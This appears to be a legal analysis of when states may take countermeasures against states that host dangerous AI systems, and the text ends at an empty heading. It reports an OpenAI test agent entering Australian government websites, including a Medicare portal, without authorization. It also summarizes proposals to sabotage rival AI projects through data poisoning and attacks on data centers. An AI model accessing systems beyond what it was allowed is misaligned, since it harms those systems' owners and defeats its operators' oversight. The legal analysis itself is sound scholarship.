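# Countermeasures and collective countermeasures against states hosting dangerous AI systems

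## What a countermeasure is and when international law allows one

A countermeasure is an act that breaks an obligation one state owes another, but that international law excuses because the other state broke the law first. It must stop short of force, and its purpose must be to make the wrongdoer comply. For instance, a government might ground another country's airline or withhold a payment that a treaty requires. Governments and courts worked out the rules in disputes over air routes, rivers and trade, and over the past decade governments have argued about how those rules apply to cyber operations. AI adds another case, because an AI system can cause serious harm in one state while the computers that run it and its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are in another, called the host state. The harmed state will want to know what it may lawfully do in response, up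 to cutting off or damaging the data center.

Within a country, the victim of such an attack would call the police or sue. States cannot depend on either option. Dias (2024) points out in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that there is no global police force. The UN Security Council can order measures to keep or restore peace, but otherwise each state is left to enforce its own rights. International courts can rule only where the states in dispute have accepted their jurisdiction, and often they have not.

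Dias illustrates the gap with Costa Rica. Between April and June 2022, two criminal groups based in Russia attacked its public agencies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Customs and tax systems stopped, teachers went unpaid, and doctors could not open their patients' records. The government refused to pay the $25 million ransom, declared a national emergency and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. In Dias's analysis, Costa Rica could have taken countermeasures only if a state was responsible, either because the attack was the state's own or because the state had failed in a duty to stop the groups. Costa Rica could then have tried to disable the servers behind the attack, frozen the responsible state's assets or suspended payments it owed to that state.

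### A breach that the law excuses

An internationally wrongful act is an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The conduct of a ministry or an army counts, as does that of private persons who exercise governmental authority or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the company operates there. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) agree that an act can be wrongful without causing physical damage.

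The injured state is the one whose own rights the wrongdoer has breached. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, explains in its commentary *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* that when the injured state responds with a countermeasure, its own obligation stays in force. Breaching that obligation is not wrongful, but only for as long as the conditions for a countermeasure hold.

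The excuse also applies only against the state that provoked the countermeasure. The Commission cites the *Cysne* arbitration of 1930 between Portugal and Germany, in which the tribunal accepted reprisals only against the provoking state but conceded that citizens of an innocent state might suffer indirectly. In 2008 another tribunal considered a tax that Mexico had defended as a countermeasure against the United States. An American investor, Corn Products International, had challenged the tax under the North American trade agreement. The tribunal held that a countermeasure may damage an outsider's interests but cannot override its rights, and that the agreement gave investors rights of their own. Under this rule, a third state can complain if a countermeasure breaches its treaty rights, but a foreign firm cannot complain merely because it loses business.

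A countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach it responds to. The International Law Commission (2001), in *Countermeasures*, rejected such a requirement, partly because an injured state may not owe the other state a matching obligation that it could suspend. The Commission did think that a measure in the same field was more likely to be proportionate. A state under cyberattack may therefore freeze the responsible state's assets, and a state whose airline has lost its landing rights may in principle respond with a cyber operation.

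Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful response, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. Because it breaks no rule, it needs no prior wrongful act. Whether a measure is retorsion or a countermeasure depends on what the acting state has promised. An embargo is retorsion if the two states have no trade agreement, but if they have guaranteed each other market access, it is a breach and the state imposing it needs a legal excuse.

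Countermeasures also differ from four other grounds on which a state might act against a data center abroad. Self-defense permits military force, but only in response to an armed attack. The plea of necessity excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, even if the state it affects has done nothing wrong. A host state that consents to a foreign operation on its soil cannot call it a breach as long as the operation stays within what was agreed. The Security Council can act under its own UN Charter powers, which include authorizing force, whether or not any one state has suffered a breach.

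### Where the rules come from

Nearly every argument about countermeasures begins with the Articles on State Responsibility, a general text on breaches of international law and their consequences. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 1949 and completed the Articles in 2001. Article 22 excuses a breach that qualifies as a countermeasure. Articles 49 to 53 set out the purpose and limits of countermeasures, the steps a state must take first, and when the measures must end. Article 54 deals with states other than the injured one. The Articles are not a treaty, and in 2001 the UN General Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments.

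Countermeasures used to be called "reprisals", a term that also covered armed action. In the *Naulilaa* case of 1928, between Portugal and Germany, an arbitral tribunal required that a reprisal follow a prior wrong and a prior demand, and be in some proportion to the wrong. After the UN Charter banned the use of force, lawyers came to reserve "reprisals" for acts in wartime and needed another term for peaceful measures. They took "counter-measures" from a tribunal's 1978 ruling in an airline dispute between France and the United States. France had refused to let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's service to Los Angeles. The International Court of Justice used the term two years later in the case of the American hostages in Tehran.

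The change of name did not end the distrust. James Crawford, who guided the final stage of work on the Articles, conceded that countermeasures carry "a history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy" (quoted by Chen and colleagues). While the Commission was drafting, many developing countries pointed out that a right to enforce the law oneself is worth most to states with the means to use it. Dias finds, however, that most of them were objecting to the policy and accepted that the right existed.

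Brazil goes further in a 2021 statement to a UN compendium. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research center in Tallinn, reproduces the statement as *National position of Brazil (2021)*. Brazil accepts the Commission's rules on attribution as existing law, but doubts that enough states have followed its rules on countermeasures, or regarded them as law, to make them binding. It describes the countermeasures provisions as having "a strong element of progressive development", a diplomatic term for proposing new law rather than recording existing law. It also urges caution in cyberspace because attackers can disguise themselves as someone else, states differ widely in their ability to trace an attack, and the speed of events makes escalation more likely.

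The United States has also expressed doubts. While the Articles were still in draft, it told the Commission that, beyond necessity and proportionality, the conditions on countermeasures were "far from clear". If correct, this objection would loosen the limits on countermeasures but preserve the right to take them, whereas Brazil's would put the right itself in question. In October 2025, Thornton (2025) repeated for the United States, in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, that certain articles go beyond existing custom, but did not name them. The British delegate, in the United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), likewise described the text as part codification and part proposal.

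Brazil has the weaker case on the right to take countermeasures itself. International tribunals have accepted the right since the 1970s, as did most states that commented on the drafts. The Chinese and European members of Chen and colleagues' group both treat it as established custom, though the Chinese members add that its use in cyberspace is acceptable only if the safeguards work as well there as elsewhere, which they think is still unclear. The proportionality requirement is also well established. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body called it a recognized principle of customary law in 2002. The procedural requirements to give a warning and offer to talk are less well established.

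A treaty could settle this, but none is close. In the autumn of 2025, the General Assembly's legal committee again debated whether to turn the Articles into a convention. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, some delegations wanted the certainty of a convention, while others feared that negotiations would undo rules that courts already apply. The question will come up again in 2028.

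### Custom, national positions and the Tallinn Manual

Until then the law on countermeasures remains mostly customary. Custom forms when states generally act in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief opinio juris. A state's words can supply both the practice and the belief. A diplomatic protest is state practice, and a government's published legal opinion is evidence of what it believes.

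This evidence is unusually hard to gather for countermeasures. As Dias observes, states seldom label what they do. A government that freezes another's assets may be taking a countermeasure, using an exception written into a treaty or simply being unfriendly, and it often does not want to say which. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that expressly provides for countermeasures against economic pressure, is a rare exception. Many of the acts in cyberspace are also secret.

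That is why lawyers pay close attention to national positions, the statements in which governments set out how they think international law applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* compares these positions, which vary in how much detail they give. Australia's 2020 passage is two short paragraphs, while Costa Rica's 2023 position, published the year after the ransomware attacks, goes through the conditions one by one and specifies when a state may skip the warning. Most of the governments that affirm a right to cyber countermeasures are in developed countries. Chen and colleagues report that Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union have published positions that leave countermeasures out.

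China's position is less clear. In 2001 it accepted countermeasures, provided they were restricted, but in 2017 it strongly opposed including them in a UN report on cybersecurity. It has said little about them since. Chen and colleagues link this silence to China's law against foreign sanctions, parts of which may have to be justified as countermeasures. Treating any of these silences as agreement would be rash. In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue found that only eleven states had commented by February 2025 on the narrower question of whether a state that was not itself injured may join in.

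The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, edited by Michael Schmitt and published by Cambridge University Press in 2017, sets out rule by rule how a group of international lawyers convened by the CCDCOE understood the existing law on cyber operations, and notes where they disagreed. It often gets more credit than it should. The lawyers wrote in a personal capacity, and the manual is neither a treaty nor a statement of the views of NATO or any government. It is a careful expert reading that is useful for finding the arguments, but it cannot create customary law, because only states can do that.

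### The test

Reduced to a checklist, with the relevant articles in brackets, the law asks seven questions of a state that wants to take a countermeasure.

1. Has the target state already committed an internationally wrongful act? (Article 49)
2. Has the injured state called on it to comply, announced the countermeasure and offered to negotiate, or is the matter too urgent for an announcement? (Article 52)
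3. Is the purpose to end the breach or obtain reparation, and not to punish? (Article 49)
4. Are the effects reversible as far as possible, so that normal relations can resume? (Article 49)
5. Is the measure in proportion to the injury, given the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake? (Article 51)
6. Does it avoid any threat or use of force? (Article 50)
7. Is the acting state the one whose rights the target breached? (Article 49, with Article 54 leaving open what other states may do)

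Under Article 50, a countermeasure may not involve force, infringe fundamental human rights, or breach the humanitarian rules against reprisals or any other norm from which states can never depart. The acting state must also respect the inviolability of embassies and diplomats and follow any dispute settlement procedure that binds it and the target. Article 53 requires the countermeasure to end once the target complies.

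An injured state whose countermeasure fails any one condition commits a wrongful act of its own. When Hungary abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the river. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty and that Czechoslovakia had aimed its response at the right state, but held the diversion unlawful because it was disproportionate.

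### An invented case

Suppose that a private company runs an AI system in a data center in state H, and that the system is attacking hospital networks in state V. Someone may be misusing the system, or it may be acting outside the company's control. Either way, it is a dangerous AI system, meaning one that is causing serious harm in another state or that people fear soon will. The data center also serves banks in H and customers in state T, which is not involved in the dispute. State F, an ally of V, is unaffected by the attack but would like to help.

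H is the host state, and F and T are non-injured states. If V takes the building offline, businesses in T may lose their service. Whether T can object depends on whether V has broken an obligation it owes to T or has only damaged T's interests.

V has suffered harm, but it may not be an injured state in the legal sense. The company is private, so its conduct does not count as H's merely because the servers are in H's territory. Without a breach by H itself, V can recall its ambassador or cut off voluntary aid, since both are lawful anyway, but it has no right to take countermeasures against H. To do so, V would have to show that H directed the attack or failed in a duty of its own. The most likely such duty is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps against harm to other states that it knows is coming from its territory.

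## The wrongful act the host state must have committed first

In the invented case, where a private company's AI system in state H is attacking hospitals in state V, V can take countermeasures only if H itself has committed a breach. H could be in breach because the attack counts as its own conduct, because it failed in a duty to stop harm that it knew about, or because it broke a treaty. Otherwise, V must rely on some other legal ground, however dangerous the system is.

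### When an AI system's conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its ministries, armed forces, courts and local governments (Article 4). If H's army runs the AI system, the attack on V is H's attack. This is true even if the officers had orders to do something else, since Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Arguing that the software acted by itself would not help H much either, because the army chose to use it.

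H could still argue that the rule it allegedly broke requires intent. Tsvetelina van Benthem raises this problem in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). She imagines a state whose defensive AI model interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of fault, so whether intent is required depends on the particular rule.

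Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs prisons, but only while they act in that capacity. An AI company that screens travelers for H's border agency acts for H when it does that screening, but not when it tests a new model for its own purposes.

For other private persons, V has to show under Article 8 that they acted on H's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the Court refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, overall control,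 to organized armed groups, but the Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. On either test, H does not control an AI company merely by licensing it, subsidizing it or buying its products. Even owning the company is not enough unless H uses its ownership to direct the operation.

An AI system that acts against its private operator's wishes will usually fail this test. Article 8 covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons", which an AI system is not, so V needs some human conduct to attribute to H. V can point to the company's carelessness in testing or releasing the system, but H did not order that carelessness, and a company that has lost control of its own system is very unlikely to be carrying out a government's plan.

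Government contracts make attribution harder to judge. Suppose H hires the company to look for weaknesses in H's own networks, and the company's agents move on to V's hospitals. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it is responsible even if the contractor ignored particular instructions. H's responsibility would depend on whether its officials were supervising the agents or only waiting for a report.

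H can also make the attack its own afterward by acknowledging and adopting it (Article 11). The leading example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, but held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to keep the hostages as a means of pressure. Approval alone is not enough. H would not adopt the AI attack by expressing regret or saying nothing, but it might by ordering the company to keep the system running until V made concessions.

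The Court also held Iran responsible for the first days of the crisis, because Iran had a duty to protect the embassy and had done nothing. A state can thus be responsible for its own inaction even when the attackers' conduct is not attributable to it.

### Failing to stop known harm

Outside special cases such as embassies, a state's duty to act against private attackers rests mainly on the *Corfu Channel* case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had warned no one. The Court said every state has a general obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

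*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) traces this duty to the earlier *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which fumes from a private smelter in Canada had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible, but limited the principle to cases where the consequences were serious and clear and convincing evidence established the injury.

V would therefore have to establish that the harm is serious and affects its rights, that H knew about it, and that H failed to take feasible measures. Knowledge is likely to be the hardest to prove. In *Corfu Channel* the Court refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, since a victim usually cannot investigate inside another state. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and its lookouts could hardly have missed a minelaying operation.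 V could similarly point to a safety report that the company had filed with H's regulator, or to an earlier incident reported in the news. V's simplest course is to notify H directly, with enough technical detail for H to find the system.

How much H must then do depends on its means. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case over the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice described the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but does not breach the duty merely because it fails. If H orders the company to disconnect the system, H may have complied even if the system has already copied itself elsewhere. A government with few technical staff also has to do less than one with a large cybersecurity agency.

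Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Okwori lists Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom among those that call it voluntary, and suggests that they appear to be following the 2007 judgment. If so, the judgment does little to support their view, since the Court found Serbia in breach of the duty to prevent. Their better argument is that UN reports on cybersecurity list the duty among voluntary norms, and that states have not acted as if a binding cyber rule existed. Australia also words its national position cautiously, saying that a state "should" take reasonable steps if it knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it.

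The case for a binding duty seems stronger. The *Corfu Channel* rule is general, and governments have agreed that existing international law applies to cyberspace, so there is no obvious reason to require separate proof of the duty for each technology. The objections also concern only cyberspace. If an AI system in H were helping a group release a pathogen in V, H could not answer that the duty is voluntary online. Still, a state that takes countermeasures for a breach of due diligence in cyberspace relies on a rule that several likely host states reject. If it is wrong about the law, its own act is unlawful.

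A further dispute is whether H must look for trouble or may wait until someone reports it. Okwori argues that a duty to monitor networks is the most important step in preventing cyber harm, but concedes that it raises problems of state capacity and privacy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought the duty did not include monitoring. An awkward result of the majority view is that a host state is legally safer if it avoids learning anything than if it inspects.

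Monitoring may be easier to justify for AI than for the internet in general. Only a limited number of companies can train the most capable models, and a state could require them to report incidents without reading everyone's traffic. But even where such a system would be wise, states are not yet legally obliged to set one up.

### Breaking a treaty

A treaty can make V's case much easier to prove, because it may require H to control private actors in specific ways. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, each party must take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. If H knowingly let a company offer an AI system that designs such weapons, V could argue that H had broken the convention, and V would not have to show that H directed anyone.

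The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its parties to criminalize intentional unauthorized access to computers and to help each other investigate. It does not make a state responsible for every intrusion from its territory. A host state would breach it by having no such criminal law, or by refusing without a permitted reason to preserve data that another party needs as evidence.

V has to be a party to the treaty to rely on it in this way, and the treaty may restrict what V can do about a breach. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, have to take their trade complaints through its dispute system before they retaliate.

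### The OpenAI intrusion in Australia

Something close to the invented case happened on June 19, 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

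OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. On September 10, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. At a hearing in October, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

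Reports differ on what the agent reached. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics and said that the agent had accessed non-public files, but that none were believed to contain personal information. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), listed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its email to Services Australia, the company added that the model had read parts of program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. It had found no evidence that the model had opened patient-level records, taken credentials or deleted anything. Two articles gave descriptions that do not fit these statements. Hall's (2026) *OpenAI’s agent hacking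 Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* ran under a subheading about "health care records", and Smalley and Greig's (2026) *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* described the portal as containing private information.

There were also doubts about whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. This would explain how the agent got in, but probably not everything it did there. OpenAI's email described a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, and Services Australia's security team confirmed a vulnerability. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed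 government websites in unauthorized ways. An unauthorized intrusion therefore took place, though a minor one.

On the known facts, the intrusion cannot be attributed to the United States, so it was not also a wrongful act by that state. OpenAI is a private company, it was running the evaluation for its own purposes, and researching Australian health spending is not an exercise of American governmental authority. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nothing suggests Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. There is also no sign that Washington adopted it afterward. Van Benthem accordingly places the case among incidents that have so far involved companies and governments rather than relations between states.

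A claim based on due diligence would depend on what the US government knew. The date it first learned of the intrusion does not appear to be public. It can hardly have known at the time, since OpenAI itself found out only during a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Australia could try to argue that the US government should have known. The research group Transluce, whose work Martin describes, used public website-scanning records to show that agents it linked to OpenAI were probing an Australian health agency and two American sites in May and June. A US agency watching for such activity might have seen it. But this helps Australia only if a host state has a duty to watch for such activity, which is the least supported part of due diligence.

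The 83-day delay does not establish a wrongful act by the United States either, because OpenAI's silence is no more attributable to it than the intrusion was. If an American agency had learned of the incident in August and kept quiet while the portal was still vulnerable, Australia could compare the United States to Albania, which knew about the mines and did not warn the approaching ships.

Even with proof of knowledge, the harm was probably too slight. The agent took statistics and file names, and nobody has reported lasting damage. But feasible measures clearly existed. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. A regulator could have required that in advance. If a similar but more harmful intrusion happened today, the United States would be in a weaker position than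 in June. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so Washington could not plausibly plead ignorance of the risk.

The case would remain uncertain even if a US agency had been running the agent. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides governments into three camps on whether entering a foreign computer system breaches sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access by a state is a breach. Most Western states, like the *Tallinn Manual*, require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with an inherently governmental function. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position. The Medicare intrusion would have been a breach under the French view as soon as the agent got in. Australia would struggle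 to show a breach under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test because the portal kept working, and it would have to show coercion under the British view.

Australia could still look for a breach of treaty. Both Australia and the United States are parties to the Budapest Convention, which the United States would breach if it refused without justification to preserve OpenAI's records of the incident, but no such refusal has come to light. On the public evidence, Australia therefore had no right to take countermeasures against the United States. It has directed its response at OpenAI, with a parliamentary inquiry and a review of whether the company broke Australian law.

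### Why a countermeasure cannot come first

Suppose H's company has not attacked anyone, but V's experts are convinced that its next model will. V still cannot take countermeasures, because Article 49 permits them only against a state that "is responsible" for a wrongful act. In the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice required that the wrongful act come before the response.

The same judgment distinguishes preparing a wrongful act from committing it. Czechoslovakia began building the works that would divert the river in November 1991 and dammed it in October 1992. Hungary argued that the breach began with construction. The Court disagreed, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the plan before it dammed the river. By this reasoning, a state that is training an AI system for an unlawful attack has not yet broken the rule against the attack.

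Under Article 14, a state generally breaches a duty to prevent harm only when the harm occurs. The Court applied this rule to genocide in 2007, holding that a state cannot be responsible for failing to prevent a genocide that never took place. Lax supervision of an AI company therefore does not, by itself, breach the duty of due diligence toward V.

V cannot take countermeasures before H has broken an obligation, even if the first harmful event could be a catastrophe. A countermeasure is excused because of what the other state has done, and its purpose is to press that state to return to compliance. If a forecast were enough, any government could excuse sabotage with its own prediction about a rival, and nobody could check that prediction once the sabotage had succeeded. In a real emergency, a state can still plead necessity or, in the view of many states, act in self-defense against an imminent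 armed attack.

A state can commit a breach before any harm occurs if it fails to take a precaution that international law requires. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had violated general international law by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. V might argue that H likewise had to assess the risks of a powerful AI system before letting a company train it. No court has extended the duty that far. If one did, V could take countermeasures to make H carry out the assessment, but destroying a data center would be disproportionate to H's failure to assess the risks.

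### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

The bar on early action is a serious problem for one of the best-known proposals on AI and national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what happens if one state is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state loses control of the AI, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals will want to stop the project before it succeeds, since either outcome threatens their survival. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

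Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. Training runs often go wrong for unclear reasons, which helps a saboteur stay hidden. Putting a data center deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the facility would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

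"Superintelligence Strategy" also argues that the alternatives are weak. It predicts that a voluntary pause would fail because no one could verify it, and that a national crash program would provoke the sabotage its planners hope to avoid. It argues that the threat of sabotage works without a treaty, provided each side knows the other can carry it out. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, it recommends that states make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services. This is a reasonable account of the incentives, and governments may well act on them whatever the law is.

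It is hard to name a legal rule that a state breaks by training a powerful AI model. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one, by treaty or otherwise. If a state may build up its army without wronging its neighbors, it may presumably train such a model too. A treaty limiting AI training would supply such a rule, but without one, a rival that sabotages the training cannot justify this as a countermeasure.

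Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, reach a similar conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, where they ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. In their view, China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not invoke self-defense. A prohibited intervention in American affairs might justify countermeasures, but they think China's AI development does not qualify as one in most cases.

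They argue that the United States may still be able to sabotage the data lawfully, because some sabotage breaks no rule and so needs no excuse. As they read it, international law prohibits neither cyber sabotage nor espionage as such. Poisoning a data set would probably not amount to a use of force. It could still be a prohibited intervention if the aim were to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but they think a carefully designed operation could avoid this. They say they are not advocating such operations.

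This argument depends on which view of sovereignty is correct. Corn and Jensen treat non-intervention as the main limit on acts below the level of force, which is close to the British position. On the French and African Union view, an American operation would be unlawful as soon as it entered a computer in China. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward that view, partly because states now want protection for their own AI systems. The table applies the three views to some of the lower steps on the ladder. Kurosaki discusses the first two acts, and the last row extends the same tests to physical damage.

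| Act by a foreign state | France and the African Union | *Tallinn Manual* and most Western states | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Breach of sovereignty | Probably no breach, since the system keeps working | Probably no breach, since nothing is coerced |
| Poisoning training data | Breach of sovereignty | Disputed, and hard to prove until the model misbehaves | Probably no breach, unless it is coercive |
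| Damaging the cooling system by a cyberattack | Breach of sovereignty | Breach of sovereignty | Breach if it is coercive or amounts to force |

A government that relies on the permissive view has to accept that other states may rely on it too. If the United States may lawfully poison Chinese training data, China may do the same to American data, and the United States could not respond with countermeasures because China would have broken no rule. If the stricter view is right, the sabotage itself is the wrongful act. The state that was building the AI system is then the injured state and may take countermeasures against the saboteur.

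## When the injured state is mistaken about the host state

Suppose that V does wait until the attack on its hospitals has begun. V concludes that H knew about the attack and did nothing, and uses a cyber operation to disable the AI system in H's data center. An investigation then shows that nobody in H's government knew what the system was doing and that H had broken no obligation to V. Without a prior breach by H, V has no excuse for its own breach in disabling the system.

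According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 49, in *Countermeasures*, a state that relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk" and may be responsible for a wrongful act if the assessment is incorrect. The test is objective, so a tribunal would ask whether the host state committed a breach, and the injured state's reasons for believing it did would not settle the matter.

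### Whether an honest mistake is an excuse

CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* applies this rule to a state that another state has deliberately deceived. State A damages state B's power grid with malware designed to look like state C's work, and B's intelligence services find information that seems to confirm C's involvement. B then attacks C's electricity authority and causes power cuts across the country. CCDCOE concludes that B is responsible to C, even though B acted in error. A is responsible for its attack on B but not for B's attack on C, because A did not assist, direct or coerce B, and tricking another state is not in itself a breach of international law. C can therefore claim only against B.

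That result is harsh for B, and an old argument for a softer rule draws on the 1978 airline dispute between France and the United States. The tribunal wrote that a state may take countermeasures when a situation "in one State's view" involves a violation, which, read alone, suggests that belief is enough. The Commission rejects that reading because the tribunal went on to find that France had broken the agreement, and so never decided whether a mistaken belief would be enough. Dias also mentions a milder suggestion, that good faith might reduce a state's responsibility without removing it, and cites work on this by Omer Elagab, Lori Damrosch and Mary Ellen O'Connell.

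Few governments address the question directly, but those that do mostly support the strict rule, under which a state that targets the wrong state is responsible even if its mistake was reasonable. In the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, the United States accepted in 2016 that it could be held responsible if it blamed the wrong state. Finland says that a countermeasure taken without a real breach is a wrongful act. Norway advises a state in doubt to choose retorsion, which is lawful whoever was to blame. Canada comes closest to the softer view, since it asks only that a state have "reasonable grounds to believe" the target was responsible before acting, but it does not say that such grounds excuse a state that turns out to be wrong.

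The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says a state should judge attribution as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. According to CCDCOE, a state that meets this standard but takes countermeasures against the wrong country still commits a wrongful act.

The best argument for excusing an honest mistake is that V may not have time to become certain. If its hospitals are already failing, a rule that makes V liable for every error may deter it from acting even when it is right. The argument against is that H has lost a data center without having done anything wrong, and V should bear that loss because it chose to act. An excuse for reasonable belief would also be hard to police, because V would be judging its own evidence and could keep most of it secret. The strict rule is the more convincing reading of the law, and good faith fits better as a reason to reduce what V owes than as an excuse.

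### How international law treats mistakes elsewhere

In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for using force if it mistakenly believed it was under armed attack, and other governments, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

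Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tentatively concluded in 2020 that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state that uses force in self-defense. He limited this to on-the-spot reactions made with no time to deliberate. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise judges a claim of self-defense by what the state could reasonably have known when it acted.

Combined with the strict rule on countermeasures, this has the odd result that V might escape responsibility for a mistaken missile strike but not for a mistaken cyber operation that hurt nobody. Timing explains part of the difference, because a state normally takes a countermeasure only after making a demand and offering to talk, which gives the accused state a chance to correct the error. That explanation is weaker when an AI system is still attacking and V skips the warning because the matter is urgent, so an exception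 for honest mistakes would be easiest to defend in that case. The United States and Finland make no such exception, and the Commission's commentary treats countermeasures like every other excuse in the Articles.

Even the more lenient fields of law do not excuse every mistake that looked reasonable to the person who made it. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members whom they wrongly believed to be about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 1995 that the soldiers had honestly believed this for good reasons. It still found the United Kingdom in breach of the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. By the same reasoning, if V's analysts had been careless, V would not be excused just because an official trusted their confident report.

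The usual test in the law of war is whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have made the same decision. Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” in War* that states, not only individuals, are legally responsible for preventing certain mistakes. But how a mistake affects a state's responsibility is unsettled in the law of war too, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* attributes this difficulty to gaps in the law that predate AI.

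### Four ways to be wrong

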